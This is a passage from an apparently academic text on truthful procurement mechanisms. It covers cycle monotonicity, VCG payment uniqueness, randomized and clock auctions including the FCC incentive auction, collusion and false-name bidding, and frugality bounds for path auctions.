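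Weak monotonicity rules out such reversals. If an agent gets bundle $S$ when it reports $c$ and bundle $S'$ when it reports $c'$, then

$$c(S) + c'(S') \;\le\; c(S') + c'(S).$$

Adding the two DSIC inequalities for the pair cancels the prices and gives the condition. When the agent has a single private cost, the condition requires that its workload never increase as its reported cost rises.

A rule can pass this test for every pair of reports even when no payments would make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. For example, a courier will get one of three routes and has one of three possible lists of route costs. The rule assigns a route for each list.

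| | North | East | South | Route assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | North |
| List 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | East |
| List 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | South |

For lists 1 and 2, the assigned routes cost 5 + 5 = 10 and the swapped routes cost 4 + 7 = 11, so the pair passes. The other two pairs have the same totals, so they pass too. But a courier with list 1 would spend 1 less on East than on North, and so will claim list 2 unless North pays at least 1 more than East. By the same reasoning, East must pay at least 1 more than South, and South at least 1 more than North. Together, these conditions require North to pay at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible.

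Cycle monotonicity is the condition that this rule breaks. For any chain of reports $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with bundles $S_1, \dots, S_k$, it requires

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} c_m(S_m) \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{k} c_m(S_{m+1}), \qquad S_{k+1} = S_1.$$

In the courier's case the left side is 15 and the right side is 12. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that an allocation rule has DSIC payments if and only if it passes this test for every finite cycle. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), he describes the result as an extension of a theorem in convex analysis by Tyrrell Rockafellar. Rochet's result requires only that agents value money in the same way at every level of wealth, so it also covers agents whose cost for several tasks together differs from the sum of the separate costs.

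Checking every cycle is laborious. In *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, Archer and Kleinberg wrote that they knew of only one mechanism, from 2007, whose designers had worked directly from the cycle inequalities. Checking pairs is often enough. Saks and Yu proved in 2005 that weak monotonicity suffices when there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's possible cost lists form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible lists is also possible. If the courier could have any weighted average of the three lists, both conditions would hold, and any rule that assigned the routes as in the table would fail the pair test for some other pair of lists.

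The theorem covers indivisible tasks whose costs can be any non-negative numbers. It fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, as when agents can share a task in any proportion, even for an agent with only two private numbers. Archer and Kleinberg show that, in this case, a rule is DSIC on a convex set of possible costs if it is DSIC on every two-dimensional slice of that set. They also show that a rule is DSIC everywhere if it is DSIC within a small neighbourhood of each report.

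### Payments as shortest paths

The proof that cycle monotonicity is sufficient also gives the payments. It uses a graph with a point for each possible report of one agent and an arrow from each report $c$ to each other report $c'$. If $S$ and $S'$ are the bundles assigned to $c$ and $c'$, the arrow's length is $c(S') - c(S)$, the extra cost, possibly negative, to an agent with costs $c$ of taking $S'$ instead of $S$. An agent with costs $c$ has no incentive to report $c'$ if the payment for $c'$ exceeds the payment for $c$ by no more than this length. One more point represents staying out, with no work and no payment, and the arrow to it from $c$ has length $-c(S)$. For this arrow, the same condition requires the payment for $c$ to be at least $c(S)$, which is ex-post IR.

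The lowest payments that satisfy all these conditions are the negatives of the shortest-path lengths from each report to the staying-out point. Cycle monotonicity rules out cycles with negative total length. If one existed, a path could go around it repeatedly and get shorter each time, so there would be no shortest path.

The courier's rule works if we change it so that a courier with list 3 gets North, at a cost of 4. The shortest path from list 2 goes directly to staying out and has length −5, so the payment for East is 5. From list 1, the direct arrow has length −5, but the path through list 2 has length −1 − 5 = −6, so the payment for North is 6. The shortest path from list 3 goes through list 1 and then list 2. It also has length −6, as it must, because lists 1 and 3 get the same route. The courier makes a profit of 1 with list 1, 0 with list 2, and 2 with list 3.

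When costs are a single number that can take any value, the shortest path passes through all the higher reports in tiny steps. The area payment is the negative of this path's length.

### When the VCG payments are the only ones

Because the buyer can add any sum that depends only on the other agents' reports, the payments

$$h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j\ne i} b_j(a^*)$$

are DSIC for any function $h_i$, and economists call them Groves payments. VCG is the case $h_i = C_{-i}$. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that a mechanism that always picks the efficient allocation has no other DSIC payments, provided agents may have any preferences at all, or at least any continuous ones. That assumption leaves open whether a buyer who knows more about the agents could do better.

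When the set of possible preferences is restricted, Groves payments are usually still the only ones that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy while keeping the allocation efficient. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved this for any smoothly connected set, meaning one in which any preference can be turned into any other by a smooth change that stays within the set. Every convex set is smoothly connected.

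Nisan gives a short proof for finitely many outcomes, which needs only that the set be connected. Take two bundles $S$ and $S'$, and suppose that two almost identical cost lists, $c$ and $c'$, lead to them. The DSIC inequalities trap the difference between the two prices:

$$c'(S') - c'(S) \;\le\; \text{price of } S' - \text{price of } S \;\le\; c(S') - c(S).$$

As the two cost lists approach each other, the bounds on the price difference converge, so the allocation rule alone determines that difference. If the set of possible cost lists is connected, a chain of such neighbouring bundles links any bundle to any other. The rule therefore determines every price difference, and the buyer can only raise or lower all prices by the same amount.

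This uniqueness makes the VCG payments the lowest possible for a buyer who insists on the least total cost and knows no limit on the agents' costs. An agent whose costs are high enough gets no work and earns a profit of $h_i - C_{-i}$. Ex-post IR rules out a negative profit, so $h_i$ must be at least $C_{-i}$, its value under VCG. The payments can still be far too high for the buyer, for example when buying a path through a network. A buyer who wants to pay less has to give up the least-cost allocation or relax either dominant-strategy incentive compatibility or ex-post IR. The same uniqueness produces the deficits in trade between a buyer and a seller.

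When the set is connected but not smoothly connected, a payment outside the Groves family can also be DSIC. Holmström constructed such a case, in which an agent's value has a sharp corner at exactly the decision the efficient rule picks. Gaps between the possible costs also allow more than one set of payments. In the courier's first table, a route's price can exceed the next one's by any amount from 1 to 2 and still satisfy the inequalities for that pair. In terms of arrows, the payments are unique only if the lengths of the shortest path from any report to another and the shortest path back add up to zero. *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) uses the graph to characterise uniqueness for any allocation rule and any set of outcomes, including infinite ones.

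### Ex-post IR without a single highest cost

In the last section, the agent had one private cost with a known limit, and the payment was set so that an agent at the limit breaks even. With several costs, there may be no possible list of costs that is highest for every task. Suppose A specialises, so that the buyer knows A's costs for the bridge and the road always add up to 20, with the bridge costing between 8 and 12. Then if the bridge costs A more, the road must cost less.

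The list that matters is the one at which A is least useful. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, call it the weakest type and study it for sales, where it raises the seller's revenue. For a buyer of work, the payment becomes

$$p_i(b) = \max_{\tilde c_i} C(\tilde c_i, b_{-i}) - \sum_{j\ne i} b_j(a^*),$$

where the maximum runs over all the lists agent $i$ might have, and $C$ is the least total cost for that list and the others' reports. An honest agent earns the difference between the highest such total and the actual one, which cannot be negative. The payment is never above VCG's, because the least total cost with the agent present never exceeds $C_{-i}$. It also gives an indispensable agent a finite payment if its possible costs are bounded.

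If B reports 14 for the bridge and 6 for the road, A does the bridge, and the worst list for A is the one with the bridge at 12. The total is then 18, so A receives 12, compared with 14 under VCG. If B's two reports are swapped, the worst list is the one with the bridge at 8. If B reports 11 for each job, the worst lists are those with A's bridge cost between 9 and 11, where the city does best to give A both jobs for 20. Below 9 or above 11, splitting the jobs costs less. The cost lists at which A's ex-post IR constraint binds therefore depend on the other agents' reports.

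Krishna and Perry showed in 1998 that, among efficient mechanisms, the weakest-type payment is the best the designer can do when the possible types form a connected set. If the set has gaps, the designer can sometimes do better. Say a buyer has one job, a rival has reported 15, and the agent's cost is known to be either 10 or 20. VCG pays the agent 15 if it wins, and the weakest-type payment is also 15, because the rival would do the job for 15 if the agent's cost were 20. But a payment of 10 is enough, since an agent with a cost of 10 breaks even and one with a cost of 20 would not want to win.

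Prasad and colleagues find the best efficient mechanism for any set of types, connected or not, by solving a shortest-path problem. In one of their sales, the seller knows that a bidder wants exactly one of two items and values it at 4 or more, but not which item. VCG charges the bidder 1 and the weakest-type rule charges 2, but a flat price of 4 also meets both requirements. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) uses shortest paths to find the smallest budget for procurement, such as a supervisor paying workers, when each agent's cost comes from a known finite list. The savings depend on the list being right. If the agent's cost in the example above turned out to be 12, a buyer offering 10 would lose a supplier who is cheaper than the rival.

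### Weighted versions of VCG

The proof that VCG is DSIC still works if the buyer gives each agent $i$ a positive weight $w_i$, adds a public penalty $k(a)$ to each allocation, and minimises

$$\sum_j w_j\, b_j(a) + k(a)$$

over any fixed set of allocations. Agent $i$'s payment is then a term that does not depend on its report, minus the rest of this sum divided by $w_i$.

Suppose the city doesn't want to depend on one firm and adds a penalty of 3 to any allocation in which a single agent does both jobs. C's bundle, which costs 15, now scores 18, so A and B win with 16. Without A, the best score would be 18. Subtracting the 6 that B's part costs gives A a payment of 12. By the same calculation, B receives 8. The city pays 20 instead of 16, and both requirements still hold.

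Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that in one setting these weighted versions are the only DSIC mechanisms. As Nisan states the theorem, there must be at least three outcomes, the rule must be able to choose each of them, and every agent must be free to have any value for each outcome. Agents who bear only the cost of their own tasks don't meet the last condition, because it also allows an agent to care which rival does the road and to gain or lose from an allocation that gives it no work.

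Rules other than weighted VCG can also be DSIC for such agents. If each agent's cost for both jobs is the sum of its costs for each, the city can award the jobs separately and multiply A's report by 1.5 for the bridge but not for the road. Each award is DSIC on its own, and an agent's total profit is the sum of its profits from the two, so the whole mechanism is DSIC. This is not weighted VCG, because A's weight differs between the jobs. In *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky extended Roberts's theorem to some narrower sets of preferences that they call flexible. Nisan described the range between one private number and complete freedom as "still wide open", and most problems of interest to computer scientists lie there.

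### When the buyer can only approximate the least cost

With many tasks and bundles, finding the least-cost allocation can take too long to be practical. Nisan and Ronen (2011) showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that applying the VCG formula to the results of a faster method, which finds only a fairly low-cost allocation, nearly always destroys DSIC.

Suppose there are two new firms, D and E. It would cost D 10 to repair the bridge, 12 to repair the road and 13 to repair both. It would cost E 9 to repair the bridge and 30 to repair the road. A greedy buyer assigns the bridge first and then the road, each to the firm that adds the least cost. E gets the bridge for 9 and D gets the road for 12, a total of 21, although D could have done both for 13. Without E, the greedy method would have assigned both repairs to D. E is therefore paid 13 − 12 = 1 for work that costs it 9.

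E loses 8 by reporting honestly, so ex-post IR fails. E can avoid the loss by reporting 11 for the bridge, which leads the method to give both jobs to D, so DSIC fails too. The formula still makes an agent's profit equal to a fixed term minus the total cost of the chosen allocation, so when the buyer's method doesn't find the least-cost allocation, an agent may be able to gain from a false report that leads the method to a lower-cost one.

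One repair is for the buyer to fix a smaller set of allocations in advance, ignoring the reports, and always pick the cheapest one in it. This is VCG on fewer allocations, so the proof for VCG still applies. For sales of several items at once, Nisan and Ronen proved that this is essentially the only way to keep VCG payments DSIC. A seller can, for example, consider only allocations that give all the items to one bidder. With $n$ bidders, the best of these has at least $1/n$ of the maximum total value.

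Cost minimisation has no such guarantee. Suppose one firm's costs for two jobs are 10 and 1,000, and another's are 1,000 and 6. If the city considers only allocations in which one firm does both jobs, the lowest cost it can find is 1,006, although splitting the jobs would cost 16. Nisan and Ronen proved that for a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, a DSIC mechanism with VCG payments either finds the least cost every time or can be arbitrarily far from it.

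The proof starts from reports at which the method misses the best allocation. It then raises each agent's reported costs in turn for every task that the best allocation doesn't assign to that agent. The method can't switch to the best allocation at any step, because the agent whose report was just raised would then have gained by sending the higher report when its true costs were the lower ones. By the end, every allocation except the best one is extremely expensive, and the method still picks one of those. The argument requires that costs can rise without limit, and it also applies to weighted versions of VCG.

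Nisan and Ronen also proposed a weaker fix, the second-chance mechanism. Each agent reports its costs and may add an appeal, a small program that suggests different inputs for the buyer's method. The buyer runs the method on the original reports and on each suggestion, then keeps the result with the lowest total cost under the original reports. In the example, E can report its true cost of 9 and suggest trying 11. The buyer then finds the allocation with a total cost of 13, and E breaks even.

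Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy in the strict sense, but Nisan and Ronen argue that an agent who knows of a useful lie does at least as well by telling the truth and putting the lie into its appeal. This assumes that agents study only the buyer's method, that they can't predict each other's appeals, and that the time limit on appeals is long enough. A version of the mechanism also satisfies individual rationality.

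The buyer can also drop the VCG formula. When each agent has several private costs, the fast allocation method must then satisfy cycle monotonicity, or weak monotonicity where that is enough, and few fast methods are known to do so. Even then, the buyer may gain nothing. For example, when the goal is to finish a set of tasks as early as possible on machines whose speeds differ from task to task, no deterministic DSIC mechanism has a better worst case than VCG (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*).

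## Lotteries and falling-price auctions

A buyer can meet both requirements without calculating an area payment or a VCG payment. The buyer can draw the payment at random so that only its average matches the formula, or lower a price until enough agents leave.

### Honesty on average and honesty in every draw

Suppose the buyer in the single-job example tosses a coin. On heads it runs the second-lowest-price auction, and on tails it makes A a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 12. Both mechanisms are DSIC, so honesty is A's best choice even if A sees the coin before it reports. A lottery with this property is called universally truthful. Truthfulness in expectation is weaker. It requires only that honest reporting maximise an agent's profit averaged over the mechanism's random draws, whatever the others report. An agent who could foresee the draw might then gain by lying, and honesty is guaranteed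 to be best only for agents who care about their average profit and not about risk.

Archer and Tardos accepted the weaker property when they designed a rule that assigns jobs to machines at random. Their theorem requires only that an owner's expected work never rise with its reported unit cost, and their rule meets this condition even if the owner's work rises in some draws. They pay each owner the area payment for its expected work, and this sum is the same in every draw.

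A fixed sum can leave an honest agent with a loss. Suppose the proportional sharing rule from the section on one private cost, with $\alpha = 2$ and costs of 1 and 2, sets each agent's chance of getting a single indivisible job. The agent with cost 2 gets the job with probability 0.2, and its area payment is 0.86 whether or not it gets the job. If it does, it loses 1.14. Its average profit is 0.46, but an agent that cannot afford a loss of 1.14 may stay away.

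### Paying for each unit actually assigned

The buyer can remove these losses by paying only for work the agent does. Let $w(b)$ be the agent's expected work when it reports $b$, let $P(b)$ be its expected area payment, and let $W$ be the work it gets in the actual draw. The buyer pays $r(b)\,W$, where the rate per unit is

$$r(b) = \frac{P(b)}{w(b)} = b + \frac{1}{w(b)}\int_b^\infty w(v)\,dv.$$

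The integral cannot be negative, so the rate is never below the report. An honest agent with cost $c$ makes a profit of $(r(c) - c)\,W$, which is at least zero in every draw. The average payment is $r(b)\,w(b) = P(b)$, the same as before for every report, so honesty still maximizes the agent's average profit. If $w(b)$ is zero, the agent gets no work and no payment in any draw.

In the example, the agent with cost 2 now receives 4.32 if it gets the job and nothing otherwise. The agent with cost 1 receives 3.77 if it gets the job, and the buyer still pays 3.88 on average.

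This lottery is truthful only in expectation. Suppose the buyer draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and gives the second agent the job if $u$ is below its share, $1/(1+b^2)$. If that agent learns beforehand that $u = 0.1$, it knows that any report below 3 wins. A report just below 3 earns it 6.22, compared with 4.32 for a truthful report.

For this rule, the buyer can get the stronger property by paying a threshold in each draw. When $u = 0.1$, the agent would have won with any report below 3, so it receives 3. Once $u$ is fixed, no agent can win the job by raising its report, so each draw is a DSIC mechanism with threshold payments, and the average payment is still 0.86. But the threshold has no upper limit, and in one draw out of a hundred it is at least 9.95. Under the random scheduling rule of Archer and Tardos, an owner's work is not guaranteed to fall as its report rises in every draw,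 so the buyer cannot rely on this method.

*On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2018) makes a similar change for a seller. It first designs auctions in which a bidder's expected price never exceeds its expected value, then modifies them so that no bidder ever pays more than its value, without any loss of revenue.

### Payments from randomly altered reports

The rate per unit still depends on the whole workload curve, which a buyer sometimes cannot know. Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, give the example of a network that carries other traffic. The buyer can measure the delay on the route it used, but not the delay it would have had on another. Similarly, a company that rents computers can time a job only on the machine that ran it.

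A buyer can estimate the area under a curve without bias from its height at one random point. An earlier method used this fact, but it had to run the allocation rule once more for every agent. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, removed the extra runs by using the random point in the allocation itself. Their main version is for bidders with positive values and sometimes lowers their bids. For agents with private costs, the buyer sometimes raises their reports instead. It chooses a small probability $\mu$, below one half, and treats each agent separately:

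1. With probability $1-\mu$, the buyer leaves the report $b$ alone.
2. Otherwise it replaces $b$ with $y = b/\sqrt{U}$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It then treats $y$ like a new report, leaving it alone with probability $1-\mu$ and otherwise raising it again in the same way.
3. It runs the allocation rule once on the resulting numbers, and the agent gets work $W$.
4. It pays the agent $b\,W$. If it raised the report, it adds a bonus of $y^3 W/(2\mu b^2)$.

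Every honest agent recovers its full cost in every draw, because the bonus is never negative. The average bonus is also correct. Let $\tilde w(y)$ be the agent's expected work in this lottery if it reports $y$. Because step 2 treats $y$ exactly like a new report, $\tilde w(y)$ is also the agent's expected work once the buyer has replaced $b$ with $y$. The number $y$ has density $2b^2/y^3$ above $b$, so the average bonus is

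$$\mu \int_b^\infty \frac{2b^2}{y^3}\cdot\frac{y^3}{2\mu b^2}\,\tilde w(y)\,dy = \int_b^\infty \tilde w(y)\,dy.$$

This is the information rent in the area payment for the lottery as a whole.

With suppliers whose costs are 10, 14 and 20, and $\mu = 0.01$, supplier A (cost 10) gets the job and receives exactly 10 in most auctions. About once in 200 auctions, the buyer raises A's report to a number that still wins, and A receives a bonus that is nearly always between 500 and 1,372. Averaged over all auctions, the bonus is about 4, which is what A earns under the second-lowest-price rule. This rare bonus is A's only incentive to be honest. A supplier who ignores small chances would treat the auction as one that pays the winner its own bid, and would inflate its report.

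A larger $\mu$ makes the bonus smaller but the allocation worse. Babaioff and colleagues show that the altered reports are on average $1 + \mu/(1-2\mu)$ times the original ones, so if the allocation rule minimises total cost, the expected cost of the work is at most the minimum multiplied by this factor. With $\mu = 0.01$ the bound is about 1% above the minimum. With $\mu = 0.1$ it is 12.5% above, but the typical bonus falls to between 50 and 137, and A receives one about once in 20 auctions.

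Bonuses for private costs have no upper limit, because the buyer may raise a report by any amount. With only three suppliers, there is a tiny chance that the buyer raises all three reports very far, which produces a bonus so large that the variance of A's payment is infinite. A maximum price prevents this. If the buyer refuses all reports above 30, A's bonus at $\mu = 0.01$ can never exceed 13,500.

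Bidders with positive values pose less of a problem, since a buyer can lower a bid only as far as zero. Wilkens and Sivan proved that in this case the method of Babaioff and colleagues has the lowest variance and the smallest worst-case payment, relative to the bids, of all methods that run the allocation rule once and are equally likely to leave every bid unchanged. Even so, if each bid has a 1% chance of being altered, the mechanism may have to pay a bidder 99 times the value that bidder reported. The proof does not cover private costs.

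Wilkens and Sivan also found a version for VCG payments, in which the mechanism leaves out each agent with a small probability $\gamma$. It works badly for suppliers. If we apply their formula to the single job with $\gamma = 0.01$, A does the work unpaid in about 99 auctions out of 100 and loses 10 each time. In the remaining auction, the buyer leaves A out and pays it 99 times B's cost, or 1,386. A's average profit is 3.96, but the mechanism fails ex-post IR in almost every draw. Paying per unit of work cannot fix this, because A receives money only when it has no work.

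### Lowering the price

The countdown described under the revelation principle stopped at 14, when B left. B's exit revealed A's threshold, so the buyer did not have to calculate it. The buyer learned only that A's cost was at most 14. Inventing a rival bid is therefore riskier than with sealed bids. The buyer would have to pretend that a rival was still active without knowing when A would leave, and might end up with no supplier.

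Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) explains why suppliers can recognise their best plan more easily in a countdown, where it is to leave when the price reaches their cost, than in a sealed auction, where it is to bid honestly. Li calls a plan obviously dominant if, wherever another plan first departs from it, the best possible result of the other plan is no better than the worst possible result of this one. Suppose A's cost is 10 and the price is 17. If A leaves now, it earns zero. If it plans to stay until the price reaches 10, the worst it can earn is also zero. Once the price falls below 10, leaving earns zero and staying earns at most zero. A can therefore see that leaving at 10 is its best plan without thinking about what B or C might do.

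In the sealed version, honest reporting is a dominant strategy but not an obviously dominant one. Suppose A's cost is 10. If A reports 12, its best case is that the lowest rival reports 100 and A earns 90. If A reports 10, its worst case is that a rival underbids it and A earns zero. To see that 12 is never better than 10, A has to compare the two reports for each possible rival report. In Li's laboratory experiments, people followed the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant.

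### Which allocations a countdown can reach

A buyer can run a falling-price auction with a separate price for each supplier, and the prices can fall at different speeds. When the remaining suppliers could no longer do the job without a particular one, the buyer freezes that supplier's price and the supplier becomes a winner.

Suppose a buyer wants to connect three towns, and any two of three possible links are enough. The owners' costs are 10, 14 and 20. All prices fall together until the third owner leaves at 20. Both remaining links are necessary, so each of their owners receives 20. VCG gives the same payments. For example, the cheapest network without the first link would cost 34, so the first owner receives 34 minus the second owner's cost of 14, which is 20.

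In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020), Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal showed that falling-price auctions can carry out exactly those rules that reject suppliers one at a time, always rejecting the one with the highest score. A supplier's score may rise with its own report and may depend on the reports of suppliers already rejected, but not on those of other suppliers still active.

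That restriction rules out some efficient allocations. In the city's example, A can repair the bridge, B can repair the road, and C can do both. Suppose C leaves when its price reaches 17, while A's price is 12 and B's is 8. The city then knows only that A and B together cost at most 20. Choosing them is efficient if they cost 16, but if they cost 18.5, C should have had the job. Lowering the prices of A and B further would not help, because if either left, the job could not be done. A buyer who collects sealed reports can compare the totals. Countdowns work best when suppliers are substitutes, like the links between the towns, and can go wrong when two suppliers are useful only together.

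### The US broadcast incentive auction

The largest use of the method was the US Federal Communications Commission's incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, held to buy broadcasting rights from television stations and sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. Stations that did not sell would stay on the air, possibly on another channel, so they had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other. The cheapest set of stations to buy was too hard to compute exactly, which made VCG payments impractical.

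The commission offered each station a price that fell from round to round. The price was a common base price times a number that depended on the population the station served and on how many other stations it could interfere with. Before each price cut, software checked whether the station could still get a channel alongside those that had already refused to sell. If not, the price froze. A station owner therefore only had to judge whether the current offer was worth more than the licence.

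In the first stage, the commission tried to clear 126 megahertz. The stations' prices totaled \$86.4 billion, but mobile companies offered only about \$23 billion for the frequencies. The commission reduced its target three times, and prices continued to fall. At the final target of 84 megahertz, it bought the rights of 175 stations for \$10.05 billion and sold 70 megahertz for \$19.8 billion. More than \$7 billion of the difference went to the US Treasury.

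The argument for honesty applies to an owner with a single station. An owner with several is in effect a coalition of stations that share their profits. It can refuse to sell one station, which uses up a channel and may freeze the prices of its other stations at a higher level. Ulrich Doraszelski and three other economists analysed this strategy in 2017, after private equity firms had bought stations ahead of the auction.

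### Coalitions

A mechanism is weakly group-strategyproof if no group can misreport so that every member gains. Countdowns meet this condition because the first member of a group to depart from its honest plan can't gain, whatever the others do afterwards. If it leaves too early, it earns zero, and honesty would have earned at least that. If it stays when the price is below its cost, it earns at most zero, which it could have earned by leaving.

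VCG payments fail even this test, because suppliers can all gain by misreporting their costs together without paying each other. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an electricity buyer needs 800 megawatts. Two suppliers can each provide 400, at costs of 100 and 400, and a third can provide all 800 for 600. Under VCG the first two win and receive 200 and 500. If both report zero instead, each receives 600, because without either of them the buyer would have to pay the third supplier 600.

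The two suppliers can do this because they are useful only together. The first saves the buyer nothing without the second and 100 with it. Karaca and colleagues show that VCG withstands manipulation by groups and false names exactly when the amount each agent saves the buyer shrinks as more agents join. Even then, a winner can persuade the runner-up to report a higher cost, as A and B did in the first section, so the protection applies only to groups whose members would all have lost if they had reported honestly.

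When that condition fails, one proposal is to choose payments so that no group of agents could offer the buyer a better deal. In the example, the two winners could then receive at most 600 in total, compared with 700 under VCG. Radio spectrum auctions in the United Kingdom and Switzerland have used similar rules. Under such rules, however, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies a stricter requirement, that no group can make one member better off by misreporting without making another worse off. The single-job countdown does not meet it, because B can leave early at no loss to itself and so raise A's payment. Hagen proves that in any mechanism that meets this requirement, if a group's false reports leave the amounts of work unchanged, they also leave the group's payments unchanged.

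This means that a buyer who also wants ex-post IR can end up with nothing. If each agent can supply only a limited number of units, there are finitely many ways to divide the work, and each has one fixed set of payments. Every agent therefore has a highest payment it could receive. If every agent's costs are above that amount, ex-post IR requires that none of them works. Hagen extends the result to agents without fixed limits. He also shows that no mechanism that passes the stricter test can always assign a given quantity to the lowest-cost agents, even if agents may lose money.

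Hagen does find countdowns that pass. In one, the buyer fixes in advance a price for each possible number of active suppliers, say 18 for three, 15 for two and 12 for one. If suppliers A, B and C have first-unit costs of 10, 14 and 20, C refuses 18. A and B then accept 15, and each supplies as many units as it likes at that price. A group can raise the price only if a member whose cost exceeds the price stays in, and that member loses money. The buyer gives up control of the quantity and may get more than it wants or nothing. If suppliers can also exchange money and units among themselves, Hagen proves that only a single fixed price per unit is safe.

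### False names

If the buyer cannot check identities, one agent can also form a coalition by bidding under several names. In the electricity example, suppose there are only two real suppliers of 800 megawatts, with costs of 600 and 900. If both are honest, the cheaper one wins and receives 900. But the other can enter as two companies that each offer 400 megawatts at a price of zero. VCG then pays each company 600, so the buyer pays 1,200 and the owner makes a profit of 300. The electricity costs 900 to supply instead of 600.

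In the single-job countdown, an agent gains nothing by bidding under a false name, because an extra bidder can only keep the price falling for longer. But when the buyer divides the work, as in the sharing rule for blockchains, an agent could raise its profit by registering twice. Garimidi and colleagues propose replacing that rule with a contest in which the buyer fixes the total reward and agents compete for shares of it. Agents gain nothing by registering under several names, and a larger reward spreads the work more evenly. However, the contest is not truthful, agents can lose money by entering, and the analysis assumes that they know each other's costs.

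## How much truthful mechanisms overpay in the worst case

Cai's *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory* shows with an example how expensive VCG payments can be. A buyer wants to send data between two cities, either over three links in a row, each of which costs its owner 1, or over a direct link that costs its owner 10. The buyer chooses the three links. If any one of them were missing, the buyer would need the direct link, so VCG pays each owner 10 minus the 2 that the other two links cost, which is 8. The buyer pays 24 for work that costs 3, although the direct link would have cost only 10.

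The three links save the buyer 7, and VCG pays each owner that whole saving on top of the owner's cost. If one firm owned all three links, it would receive 10. If the route had ten links costing 0.3 each, the buyer would pay 73. When a network has two separate paths, a cheaper path $P$ with $k$ links and a more expensive path $Q$, the buyer pays $c(P) + k\,(c(Q) - c(P))$ in total, where $c$ is the cost of a path.

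### A lower bound for every truthful path mechanism

Another selection rule might be cheaper, but not by much if both paths are long. In 2004, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, proved that every DSIC and ex-post IR path mechanism can be forced to pay

$$c(P) + \tfrac12\,k\,(c(Q) - c(P)).$$

For three links and total path costs of 3 and 10, the bound is 13.5. Here $k$ is the number of links in the path with fewer links, so this figure requires a rival path with at least three links. If the rival is a single direct link, the buyer can do better. The bound also doesn't hold for every set of costs. A buyer who favours one path may pay little in some cases, but will then pay at least 13.5 in another case with the same two totals.

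To see why, take two separate paths, $P$ and $Q$, with three links each. Let every link cost 1, then raise one link on $P$ and one on $Q$ to 8, so that both paths cost 10. There are nine ways to choose the two raised links, and for each choice the mechanism buys one path and rejects the other. Count each decision as a loss for the raised link on the rejected path. Nine losses among six links average 1.5 per link, so some link loses at least twice. Suppose it is a link on $Q$ that loses when $P$'s first link is raised and again when $P$'s second link is raised.

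Now leave that link of $Q$ at 8 and lower all of $P$'s links to 1. The mechanism still buys $P$, because under DSIC a selected agent that lowers its report stays selected, and each link of $P$ is useless without the others. $P$'s first link would have won with a report of 8, so its threshold payment is at least 8, and so is the second link's. The third must receive at least its cost of 1. The buyer therefore pays at least 17 for a path that costs 3. Under VCG it would pay 24.

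The total is 17 rather than 13.5 because a link must lose a whole number of times. A lottery over DSIC mechanisms can average 1.5 losses, and for such lotteries the formula bounds the expected payment. Archer and Tardos had earlier proved a bound without the factor of one half, but only for a narrower class of mechanisms.

### Where ex-post IR enters

Elkind and colleagues assume that the buyer must buy some path and that every link on it receives at least its cost. They also set payments to losing links at zero, without loss of generality, because the buyer wants to pay as little as possible. When each agent has one private cost, these payment conditions are ex-post IR.

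DSIC implies that $P$'s first link must receive at least 8 more when the buyer selects it than when the buyer rejects it. Ex-post IR ensures that a rejected link doesn't pay the buyer, so the first link must receive at least 8 when selected.

Without ex-post IR, the buyer could take the money back through fees, and the mechanism would stay DSIC as long as no owner's report affected its own fee. In Cai's example, the buyer could charge each owner its threshold minus 1, win or lose. This fee of 7 would reduce the buyer's net payment from 24 to 3. But if one owner's cost were 5 instead of 1, its link would still be selected, and the owner would keep only 1 for work that costs 5. A fee of 8 would reduce the buyer's net payment to zero. *Truthfulness on a Budget* (Serafino, Ventre and Vidali, 2019) points out that any budget is enough if the buyer may charge the agents.

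The same lower bound holds even if the law obliges owners to take part, as long as the buyer can't charge them. This is because each owner would lose if it reported a high enough cost, and its payment in that case can't be negative.

Serafino and colleagues study how a buyer can save money without imposing losses by monitoring the work. Suppose a link's cost is the time it takes to carry the data. If the owner claims the link is slower than it is, the buyer can keep it idle for the difference, so the owner bears the exaggerated cost. Paying each owner its reported cost is then enough to make honesty optimal, even for groups that share their profits, and the buyer in the example pays 3. This works only for costs the buyer can observe in this way.

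### Choosing a benchmark

Under any mechanism that meets both requirements, the payment for even a single job can be an enormous multiple of the winner's cost. Researchers therefore compare the payment with some benchmark for what competition would allow, and they call the largest possible value of this comparison the frugality ratio:

$$\text{frugality ratio} = \sup_{c}\ \frac{\text{total payment at costs } c}{\text{benchmark at costs } c}.$$

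Archer and Tardos's benchmark is the cost of the cheapest alternative that shares no agent with the winning team. In the opening example the benchmark is 10, and VCG pays 2.4 times as much. If the three winning links cost nothing, VCG pays 30, or three times the benchmark, which is the worst case for that network.

Some networks have no such alternative. Suppose the cheapest route runs from A to B to C to D over three free links, and there are also links from A to C and from B to D that cost 1 each. No agent's link is indispensable, but every other route from A to D uses at least one of the three free links, so the benchmark is undefined.

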